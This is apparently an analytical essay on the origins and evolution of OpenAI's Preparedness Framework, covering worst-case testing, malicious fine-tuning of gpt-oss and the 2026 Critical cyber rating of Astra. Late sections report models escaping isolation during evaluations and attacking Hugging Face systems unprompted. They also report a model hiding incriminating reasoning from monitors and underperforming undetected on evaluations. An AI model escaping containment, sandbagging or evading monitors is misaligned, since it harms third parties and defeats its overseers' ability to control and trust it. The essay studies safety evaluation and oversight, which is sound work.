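Madry gave that answer on 18 April 2024 at a business summit at the MIT Media Lab, according to the programme, Imagination in Action's *Forging the Future of Business with AI* (2024). The interviewer had asked about his recent work on models that fail when real data differ from their training data. In the recording that Forbes published, Madry said his specific research was perhaps not "directly applicable", but he credited his "structural thinking" about the technology.

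This exchange is weak evidence that robustness research influenced the framework. Madry was describing the value of his background as a computer scientist, and neither he nor the interviewer mentioned adversarial attacks. His answer fits general scientific training at least as well as the habits of one field. It is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI adopted particular results from his papers.

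He claims to have been "part of impetus" for the framework, which would help explain why the document exists but not who decided what went into it.

Another remark on the same panel is much closer to robustness research. Madry said he always told his team that its biggest responsibility came when an assessment found nothing troublesome, because the team might have missed something. Carlini and colleagues had given almost the same advice to researchers whose attacks failed. Madry made the remark four months after the framework was published and did not say where the idea came from. But he probably held the view while his team was writing the framework, because in a December 2023 talk, when OpenAI was still finishing it, he had said that anyone who declares a risk unreal must be very confident.

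Madry named "paranoia" as a principle in that talk, but the word is less relevant than it sounds because he was referring to unknown unknowns. On the MIT panel, he predicted that if AI did something catastrophic, it would probably be something nobody had feared. Robustness researchers usually search for the worst case within a set they have already defined. Madry worried that the set itself was wrong, which is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 criticism of this method than to the method itself.

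Mądry's emphasis was different again in his statement to the US Senate forum, three days before the talk, where he wrote that OpenAI wanted to take the discussion of catastrophic risk beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and predictions based on data. He called empirical understanding the core driver of OpenAI's work on these risks. "We really need to have science", he told Axios on the day the framework was published.

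These statements reflect a habit of measuring carefully more than one of looking for the worst case. Someone could measure average behaviour carefully and never look for the worst case. The statement's third principle was to consider AI's benefits together with its risks, which Madry described in the talk as a calculus of whether it was more beneficial to go ahead carefully or not at all. A strict worst-case rule ignores benefits. Madry's academic work combined both habits, since he ran experiments to find worst cases, but he stressed measurement when he explained OpenAI's approach to senators.

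Slides from one of Madry's keynote talks are better evidence that he saw worst-case reasoning as a general approach to safety. In the slides, hosted by the American standards agency NIST, he recommended robust control theory as "a powerful lens" for machine learning where safety is critical. Engineers use this theory to design controllers that keep a machine stable when conditions differ, within stated limits, from those they expected. His example was the min-max objective from 2017. The slides make it more plausible that he brought the same outlook to OpenAI, although they are about making models reliable and do not discuss grading catastrophic risks.

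On the MIT panel, he explicitly connected his research to his views on AI once. He said much of his work had shown that models solve problems very differently from people, and that explanations of their behaviour can therefore mislead. He was answering a question about explainability, not about the framework. He was evidently willing to point out such connections when he saw them, but he never mentioned one between robustness research and the scorecard. That omission means little, because the conversation lasted under twenty minutes and was for a business audience.

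### Other explanations

Madry was not the framework's only author. He said the whole company helped shape the governance part, which contains the safety baselines, so the rule that one High category is enough to block a release is hard to credit to him personally. The testing rules are easier to credit to him because they describe the Preparedness team's own work, but any of his colleagues on the team could have written the promise to test a worst known case.

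In the October 2023 forum post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, an OpenAI employee writing as leopold called the planned document "our version of an RSP", meaning a responsible scaling policy. This suggests an origin other than robustness research, since at least one person inside the company saw the framework as OpenAI's version of an existing type of document.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure to write such a framework. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), British officials had asked several leading AI companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas before the November summit, including responsible capability scaling, a way of managing risk as models become more capable. The request helps explain why OpenAI announced its plans in late October, but not the details of the scorecard.

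Most of the five habits are older than robustness research. Kerckhoffs' principle dates from the nineteenth century, and Carlini and colleagues also cited a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on the open design of security mechanisms. Mądry and colleagues traced their min-max formula to the statistician Abraham Wald and compared their limits on the attacker to those cryptographers use. Anyone trained in computer security could have brought the same habits to OpenAI.

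OpenAI already had such people. In its October update, it said it regularly hired outsiders to test its systems by breaking into them. It also described the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft, as having "a strong emphasis on adversarial testing". OpenAI promised to apply the lessons of the board's GPT-4 review to the framework, so adversarial testing had a documented way to influence the framework that did not depend on Madry.

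Anthropic is the best comparison because it had no robustness researcher in charge of its policy. Its policy, which came earlier, also called for the best known elicitation techniques, and it included a stated budget and a planned safety margin that OpenAI's framework lacked. If a company without Madry wrote rules at least as demanding, his presence is not needed to explain OpenAI's.

The comparison with Anthropic's policy makes the resemblance weaker evidence of influence, though it does not rule influence out, since two companies can reach the same rule by different routes. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that robustness research did or did not shape the testing rules. The reader would expect this much resemblance 90% of the time if it did and 70% of the time if it did not, since Anthropic's policy shows how easily such rules arise anyway. The resemblance then raises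 the probability of influence from 50% to only 56%. These figures are illustrative, but any reader who takes the Anthropic case seriously will change their estimate only slightly.

More distinctive features would be better evidence, because people in other fields would be less likely to invent them. Robustness researchers combine results input by input, check that a more powerful attack always does at least as well as a weaker one, and plot success against the attacker's budget. OpenAI's framework includes none of these practices and does not explicitly require a new attack for each new safeguard. Their absence suggests that nobody at OpenAI used the 2019 guide as a template. However, a short company policy would probably leave out some of this detail anyway, and the team may have kept some of it in internal instructions.

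### Verdicts on the categories and the scorecard

Robustness research probably had little or nothing to do with the choice of risk categories. The field offers no reason to pick CBRN or persuasion over other dangers, and all four categories had close precedents in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 or in other organisations' documents. Madry had been at OpenAI for about five months when the first list appeared in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the post that introduced his team, so he may have helped to draw it up. But that would be the influence of a senior employee, not of his academic field.

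The workstream for unknown unknowns is more likely to reflect his personal influence. OpenAI added it after the October post, and it matches a worry he expressed in both December and April. But it comes more from a general suspicion of tidy lists than from worst-case mathematics.

It is plausible but unproven that robustness research influenced the scorecard. The scorecard's two columns had a forerunner in the March 2023 GPT-4 report, so they are very unlikely to have started with Madry. The most likely link is the promise to test a worst known case. OpenAI left custom fine-tuning out of the March report, but by December it was promising to fine-tune models for misuse as part of its testing. Between those dates, Madry arrived after years of research on finding worst cases and took charge of the tests. But Anthropic and METR also published their proposals in that period, so the timing does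 not establish whether the change came from his research background or from their proposals.

The most reasonable guess is that several sources led OpenAI to adopt stringent tests, and that Madry's background made him readier to insist on them. If so, robustness research affected the emphasis of the testing rules more than their basic design. This guess rests on Madry's career and remarks, and a reader who gives more weight to Anthropic's example could reasonably conclude that the framework would have been much the same under someone else.

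Dated drafts from the autumn of 2023 would be the most useful new evidence. The case for an influence would be strong if the promise of a worst known case first appears in a passage or comment by Madry, especially one that refers to adversarial examples. It would mostly fail if the promise was already in a draft from before he joined, or in notes on Anthropic's policy. Accounts from the team's other early members, such as Tejal Patwardhan, could show who wrote which part and what they were reading at the time. Madry also gave a seminar on preparedness, in a series that streams on YouTube. Princeton (2024) announced it for 26 March 2024 as his own perspective on the subject, and any account he gave there of the framework's origins would be worth comparing with his answer at MIT. OpenAI could also publish the lessons it drew from the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4, which would show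 whether it had already decided before Madry arrived that its tests needed to be harder.

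## Did OpenAI test for the worst case in practice?

OpenAI kept part of its promise to test a "worst known case". From early 2024 it tested versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests. The 2023 framework also called for tests of models trained for misuse, but the first detailed public account of such a test seems to be from August 2025. By then OpenAI had narrowed the promise. In September 2026 it rated a model Critical for the first time and released it two days later, under rules that no longer included a grade after mitigations.

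### A hundred people and GPT-4

The Preparedness team published its first large experiment in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Madry, Tejal Patwardhan, Kevin Liu and Todor Markov were among the authors. The design followed the sample biology test in the framework. The team recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone then answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the team scored the answers out of ten.

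| Average gain from GPT-4, in points out of ten | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, but the groups were too small for that to be very reassuring. With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, which statisticians consider large. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from GPT-4.

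Only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the ordinary model, so their result shows what GPT-4 offered with its refusals in place. The framework's High grade for CBRN depended largely on how much a model helps people with basic training, and the students were the participants who resembled them. The study therefore did not test the worst case for the group that mattered most to the grade, although giving students an unrestricted model would have carried its own risks. Neither version could use tools such as a web browser.

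### The first real scorecards

OpenAI graded GPT-4o in an August 2024 report and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in a December 2024 report.

| Category | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

Both models were within the limit for release. OpenAI published a single grade for each category, although the template in the framework had two.

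For GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it had used various methods to bring out the model's abilities, including custom training "where relevant", but it didn't explain when that was. For o1, it reported many results for versions with and without safety training. It also warned that the results were a lower bound, since better prompts or fine-tuning might bring out more ability. A robustness researcher would agree with that warning, but the release rule included no margin for abilities the tests had missed.

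### Adler's complaint

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, examined the company's public reports for evidence that it was testing models trained for misuse. In March 2025, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (Adler, 2025) credited OpenAI with the strongest commitment in the industry, as the only company that had promised to test versions specially trained to show how capable a model could become in a dangerous field such as designing new bioweapons. Adler called this vision "truly laudable and great", but found it unclear whether OpenAI was carrying it out. He wanted every leading company to run such tests, and suggested intermediate steps for those unwilling or unable to do so.

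One commenter, Daniel, recalled warning colleagues in 2022, when his team was starting work on dangerous-capability evaluations, that the tests would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of them. His colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come later. Another reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on the day of release, because people keep building better software around it. A participant accepted this but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either.

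Adler relied on what was missing from public reports, and OpenAI may have run tests that it did not describe. His complaint is still fair, because OpenAI had made the promise in public and outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping it.

### The revision of April 2025

A month later, OpenAI replaced the beta version with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said its models had so far been safe to deploy even without safeguards, because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. It expected this to change soon, so it would need safeguards it could rely on. It was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower "deep dives" by experts to check those tests.

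OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (The 2023 definition had left the number of people open.) Applying these criteria changed the list:

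| Category in 2023 | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical threats still tracked; nuclear and radiological threats moved to a list for further research |
| Persuasion | Removed |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long unsupervised operation and self-replication moved to the research list |

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and many of them needed society-wide solutions. It added that it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence operations. Persuasion was the only category in which both GPT-4o and o1 had been graded Medium.

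Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he agreed that society and other teams at OpenAI could deal with moderately persuasive models. But the old Critical grade described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and he did not think society could cope with one. He also asked OpenAI's model o3, whose answer was that the company's reasoning was coherent but strategically unconvincing, and that persuasion should be restored at least to the research list.

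Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for the upper risk levels. In 2023 OpenAI called a model rated Critical for persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which is hard to reconcile with a finding that persuasion cannot cause severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks that have tiers.

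OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium grades, saying they had played no part in how it carried out the work, and kept only High and Critical. Outsiders can therefore no longer see a model move from Low to Medium on its way to High.

OpenAI also changed the thresholds. Previously, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could build working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects". The new wording is "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Mowshowitz had asked for a change like this in 2023, and it became important in 2026.

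### Reports instead of a scorecard

Two documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, replaced the scorecard. The Safety Advisory Group uses the test results in the Capabilities Report to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs a deep dive. For a model above a threshold, the Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic used similar reports.

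In its list of changes, OpenAI described its old method of judging safeguards as "flawed". That method reran the same capability tests on the protected model and did not require an adaptive attack. The new framework instead calls for evidence about each safeguard, such as expert red teaming that records how much effort each success took, and public rewards for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

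Another addition is even closer to the robustness literature. OpenAI now treats any single elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Carlini and colleagues gave researchers the same advice about failed attacks in 2019.

Madry moved to another role in July 2024, and OpenAI's text came closer to his old field, adversarial robustness, after that move. This makes it harder to credit him with the framework's focus on worst cases. His colleagues may have learned that focus from him, but they may equally have learned it from two years of people jailbreaking ChatGPT or from other security specialists.

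The new text also loosened some commitments. It omits the promise to repeat the tests whenever effective compute doubled. Testing now depends mainly on planned releases, though OpenAI may test a checkpoint during training if it forecasts a severe risk. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red teaming. It may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, find that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

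Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, thought the framework's new structure was more sensible than the old one. He especially liked its attention to models that might act against their developer during internal use. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he judged it "underspecified and totally inadequate" overall. OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so in his view the document was not much of a commitment. He also worried about the cybersecurity thresholds, partly because only that category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

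The objection about assurance is accurate. Whether OpenAI may release a High model depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership judge what is sufficient. OpenAI explicitly describes its long appendix of possible safeguards as illustrative.

### Fine-tuning "if the weights will be released"

The most disputed change concerns when OpenAI tests fine-tuned models. In 2023 it promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for a particular misuse, regardless of who would later have access to the models. The new aim is to approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model being released. Evaluators use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). They should then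 adapt their methods to the access that attackers are likely to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

When the new version came out, Adler objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. The text supports both points. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example, for one kind of release. In the list of changes, OpenAI promises "more detail" on elicitation but does not mention dropping the requirement. OpenAI can still run such tests on other models under the framework, but it no longer breaks a promise if it does not.

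There is a reasonable case for the change. People who use a model only through ChatGPT cannot retrain it, and robustness researchers likewise limit an attack to what the threat model allows. OpenAI also covered customers who can fine-tune a model through its services, because it counts enabling fine-tuning as a change that may require new tests.

The 2025 rule leaves a gap if a model is stolen. Suppose a model is of little use to a novice until someone trains it further on biology, after which it would count as High. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have graded the further-trained version and tightened its security. Under the 2025 rule, it may test only the model without that training, find it below High and protect the weights less well. A thief could then take the weights and do the training. This was one of the cases the original promise was meant to cover, because in 2023 OpenAI used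 the pre-mitigation grade to judge how well it needed to guard a model.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The revised framework still mentioned fine-tuning for releases of this kind. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI prepared for the release using malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model to be as capable as possible in a harmful domain to measure the worst a misuser could achieve. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of the risk from a model that users can retrain.

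The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do substantial further training on it. To find out what the attacker could achieve, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for good results.

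OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Its general abilities hardly suffered. They then trained it separately in two fields. For biology, they combined specialist questions and exercises with web browsing practice. For cybersecurity, they used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They left out self-improvement, the framework's third category, because they judged the model far from the High threshold and doubted that a little extra training would change that.

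The main comparison was with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had already assessed as below High in both fields.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on all the others |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse |
| Simulated computer networks | Neither succeeded without hints |

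Training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browser, and the model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, there were no refusals to remove, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

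The team then looked for anything its main method had missed. Training the model on another model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought that making so many attempts would be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but that the need for them would deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

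Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with open models in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

They acknowledged that their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that some of their measurements were noisy. They also noted that the scores might have been higher with more elaborate scaffolding or further training on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out at the start. They warned that a series of open releases, each slightly better than the last, could raise the frontier to High or Critical without any single release appearing to matter.

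OpenAI did not retrain rival open models, so it probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them, which errs on the side of caution. In biology, though, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests but had not been trained for biology. If the lack of such training led OpenAI to underestimate o3, a gpt-oss score below o3's would be less reassuring than it appears.

Even so, this is the best public evidence that OpenAI ran the kind of test it promised in 2023. The researchers named an attacker, gave that attacker their best methods and reported where a stronger attempt might succeed. Patwardhan was among the many people they thanked, but Madry was neither thanked nor an author. The study covers only one model, which was not OpenAI's strongest, so it does not resolve Adler's complaint about the models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

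### The first Critical rating

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as reaching the High threshold in biology. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own tests caused harm. The company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to see everything its models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got around their isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. A worst-case test of an image classifier uses only computing time, but removing a capable hacking model's safeguards for a test creates a real danger. The quality of the evaluation then depends on how well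 the model is isolated.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) linked the slowdown to the framework's requirements and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

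OpenAI made the rating definite on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

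Outside tests support the rating. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model's success rate on the Hard tasks was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top class, Elite.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' cybersecurity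 safeguards, so it noted that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also cautioned that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks by ordinary users. They matter less for the rating, which concerns what the model can do before safeguards. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

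### Which rules applied to Astra?

OpenAI rated Astra under the April 2025 version of the framework. Its September announcement linked to that version and used its wording. This made a clear decision easier, because the first of the two 2023 definitions required a model to be able to break into "all software projects", and few people would have claimed that Astra could.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but the Critical rating came first. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and would revise it. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run could continue, and said it was working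 on a framework to codify this. In November it described its current practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but no third version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

The three sets of facts are easiest to compare side by side.

| | Rule of December 2023 | Rule of April 2025 | What OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further development | Allowed only if safeguards bring the grade down to High or below | Halted until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that did not meet stricter controls and continued some that did |
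| Release | Allowed only if safeguards bring the grade down to Medium or below | Allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Released it on 3 September, with wider limits on advanced cybersecurity work |
| Evidence about safeguards | The same tests, repeated with safeguards on | Separate evidence for each safeguard | Jailbreak tests, red teaming, alignment tests and monitoring |

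OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

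Whether this amounts to the halt required in 2025 depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its Critical safeguards. On 7 August, it was still introducing stricter controls while some work on Astra continued. Eleven days later, it reported that it had defined stronger requirements over the preceding weeks and begun to implement them. On a generous reading, OpenAI halted each activity until it met the new standard, but on a strict reading, it should have stopped all development until the standard was complete. The framework's appendix describes security for High models only, so outsiders have no published Critical standard to check against.

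The 2023 rule on development would probably have led to a similar result, since it also took safeguards into account. The 2023 rule on release would have been harder to satisfy, because OpenAI would have had to show that Astra with safeguards rated Medium or lower in cybersecurity. Medium was the grade for models that speed up skilled attackers but cannot find valuable exploits in well-protected systems by themselves. In 2026 OpenAI did not have to grade Astra with its safeguards in place. It judged the safeguards sufficient and left the capability rating at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first.

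One published figure gives an idea of how Astra might have fared under the older rule. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large average improvement, but 8.5% of the attempts still got past the refusals. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, someone who tried 20 different ones would have an 83% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that detect misuse and staff who ban accounts. Even so, a refusal rate cannot establish that the worst case is safe. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks on the finished safeguards, which is closer to what robustness researchers would ask for.

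In 2023, Mowshowitz feared that the rule on development would apply too late, and he proved roughly right. In the original framework's hypothetical case, the company had six months' warning from a forecast. With Astra, OpenAI went from ordinary development to "cannot rule out" within days, and released the model less than four weeks later.

The 2023 framework also required dependable evidence that a Critical model would not begin dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. OpenAI based a test for this on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left nearby systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

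This evidence is encouraging, but another finding makes it less dependable. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could also do badly on an evaluation without being noticed when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Still, adversarial robustness methods assume that a model can't hold back during an attack, which is true of an image classifier but not of Astra. The 2025 framework's remedy for such underperformance is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model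 can do.

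## How did outsiders judge the move from MIT to OpenAI?

Few people outside OpenAI publicly judged Madry's move itself. Most press reports in October 2023 mentioned his MIT post as a credential, then described the new team's work. Criticism grew nine months later, when OpenAI gave him a different job. Critics focused more on how much power and independence the company's head of Preparedness had than on whether a professor should have joined the company.

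### Early reactions

The warmest recommendation came from leopold, a colleague at OpenAI who was trying to recruit people for the team, so it does not count as an outside judgement. In his forum post advertising the jobs, he wrote that Madry "is great" and predicted that the team would be one of OpenAI's most important for reducing the risk from AGI.

Readers of the post asked about the team rather than its leader. One wanted to know whether senior management would listen if the team concluded in a year or two that OpenAI should stop its AGI research. If not, the reader wrote, the team might be another case of corporate "safety-washing". The same reader later complained that leopold had not replied. Someone else answered that it was good in itself for a company to pay people to study the effects of its technology, and that rivals would carry on if OpenAI stopped. The first reader thought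 instead that a company that publicly admitted a terrible mistake would put its rivals under great pressure to stop too.

OpenAI partly answered the question in December 2023, when its framework left such decisions to the company's leadership and board. Madry had no veto, though his reputation may have made his advice harder to ignore.

Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor who helped interview Madry at the university in April 2024, gave the clearest favourable opinion from outside OpenAI. In the recording Forbes published, he said having a fellow MIT professor in charge of preparedness made him feel "a little more secure". Raskar was sympathetic to such moves, and thought it important for professors to take time off to share their knowledge with large technology companies and learn from them. According to the host, he had gone on leave from MIT himself and had worked at Apple, Google, Microsoft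 and Facebook.

Near the end of the session, the host asked audience members to raise their hands if they were glad Madry was working on preparedness, and told him that many were. This is weak evidence, because the show of hands took place at his own university and in front of him.

Raskar was also the interviewer who repeated the joke about Madry's theory group, in which the danger is a pretext for hiring theorists. The forum reader, by contrast, thought the danger was real and feared that OpenAI would use the team to look responsible while ignoring it. Raskar did not endorse the joke, and it is not evidence of why OpenAI created the team.

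Raskar's last question was whether anyone at OpenAI debated a concern raised by Shantanu Bhattacharya, a scientist in his group. Bhattacharya compared centralised AI development to a "Soviet model", arguing that centralisation eventually creates the potential for catastrophic failure, while people in a decentralised system check one another's work. Madry called the concern vital. He said that AI progress currently required so much computing power and focus that some centralisation was necessary. He described OpenAI's unusual corporate structure as one way of dealing with the problem, and added, "Probably we should think more."

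Bhattacharya's argument also applies to Madry's move, although Raskar did not make the connection. An expert who joins the company can no longer check its work from outside.

### The reassignment of July 2024

In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff that Madry would leave Preparedness to work on reasoning, in a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. The Information, which broke the story, called him "a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman" in its headline.

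Altman responded publicly the following Tuesday, saying that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, Kaur and Biswas of Reuters reported. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Tejal Patwardhan, one of the team's first members, would manage much of its daily work. OpenAI also told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

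OpenAI's account plausibly describes the research, since reasoning was becoming central to its models, beginning with o1 later that year. But a reasoning researcher doesn't run the tests that determine whether OpenAI may release a model, so Madry may have become more important as a researcher while losing his authority over safety.

The timing added to the suspicion. A group of Democratic senators had written to Altman on the Monday before his statement, less than a week after the reassignment, with questions about "emerging safety concerns". They asked what OpenAI was doing to meet its public safety commitments, how it measured its progress, and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats. They requested answers by 13 August.

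There is no good evidence that either event caused the other. OpenAI had announced the change only to its staff, so the senators may not have known about it when they wrote. OpenAI made the change before it received their letter, so it is very unlikely to have been reacting to the letter unless someone had warned the company.

The two events did fit a pattern that observers already had reason to worry about. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded their Superalignment team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In June current and former employees warned in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They did not believe that companies could solve this with governance structures they designed themselves, and the Preparedness Framework is such a structure.

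### Was Madry too close to Altman?

Madry had resigned in November 2023 within hours of Altman's dismissal, which is probably why The Information called him an ally. That loyalty made it harder to see him as an independent check on the chief executive, but it may also have helped him do the job. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the reassignment was particularly alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, reported nine months after the reassignment. If it is accurate, much of Madry's authority was personal and would not necessarily pass to his successors.

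There is little sign of the falling-out between Madry and Altman that the word "onetime" implies, and the reassignment does not look like a punishment. Altman praised the new project in public, and at the end of his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he thanked Madry and two others for reviewing drafts.

Even an amicable reassignment was a reason to doubt the independence of the job, because it showed that OpenAI's leadership could move the person responsible for grading its models whenever it liked, without a public explanation.

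### Madry's successors

OpenAI did not choose another professor. The next two heads came from inside the company and from a competitor.

| Head of Preparedness | Previous position | Period | Next role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT professor, already working at OpenAI | October 2023 to July 2024 | Research on reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | OpenAI executive | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team |
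| Dylan Scandinaro | AI safety work at Anthropic | From February 2026; OpenAI and the press dispute what happened to the team in July | Research on AI that improves itself |

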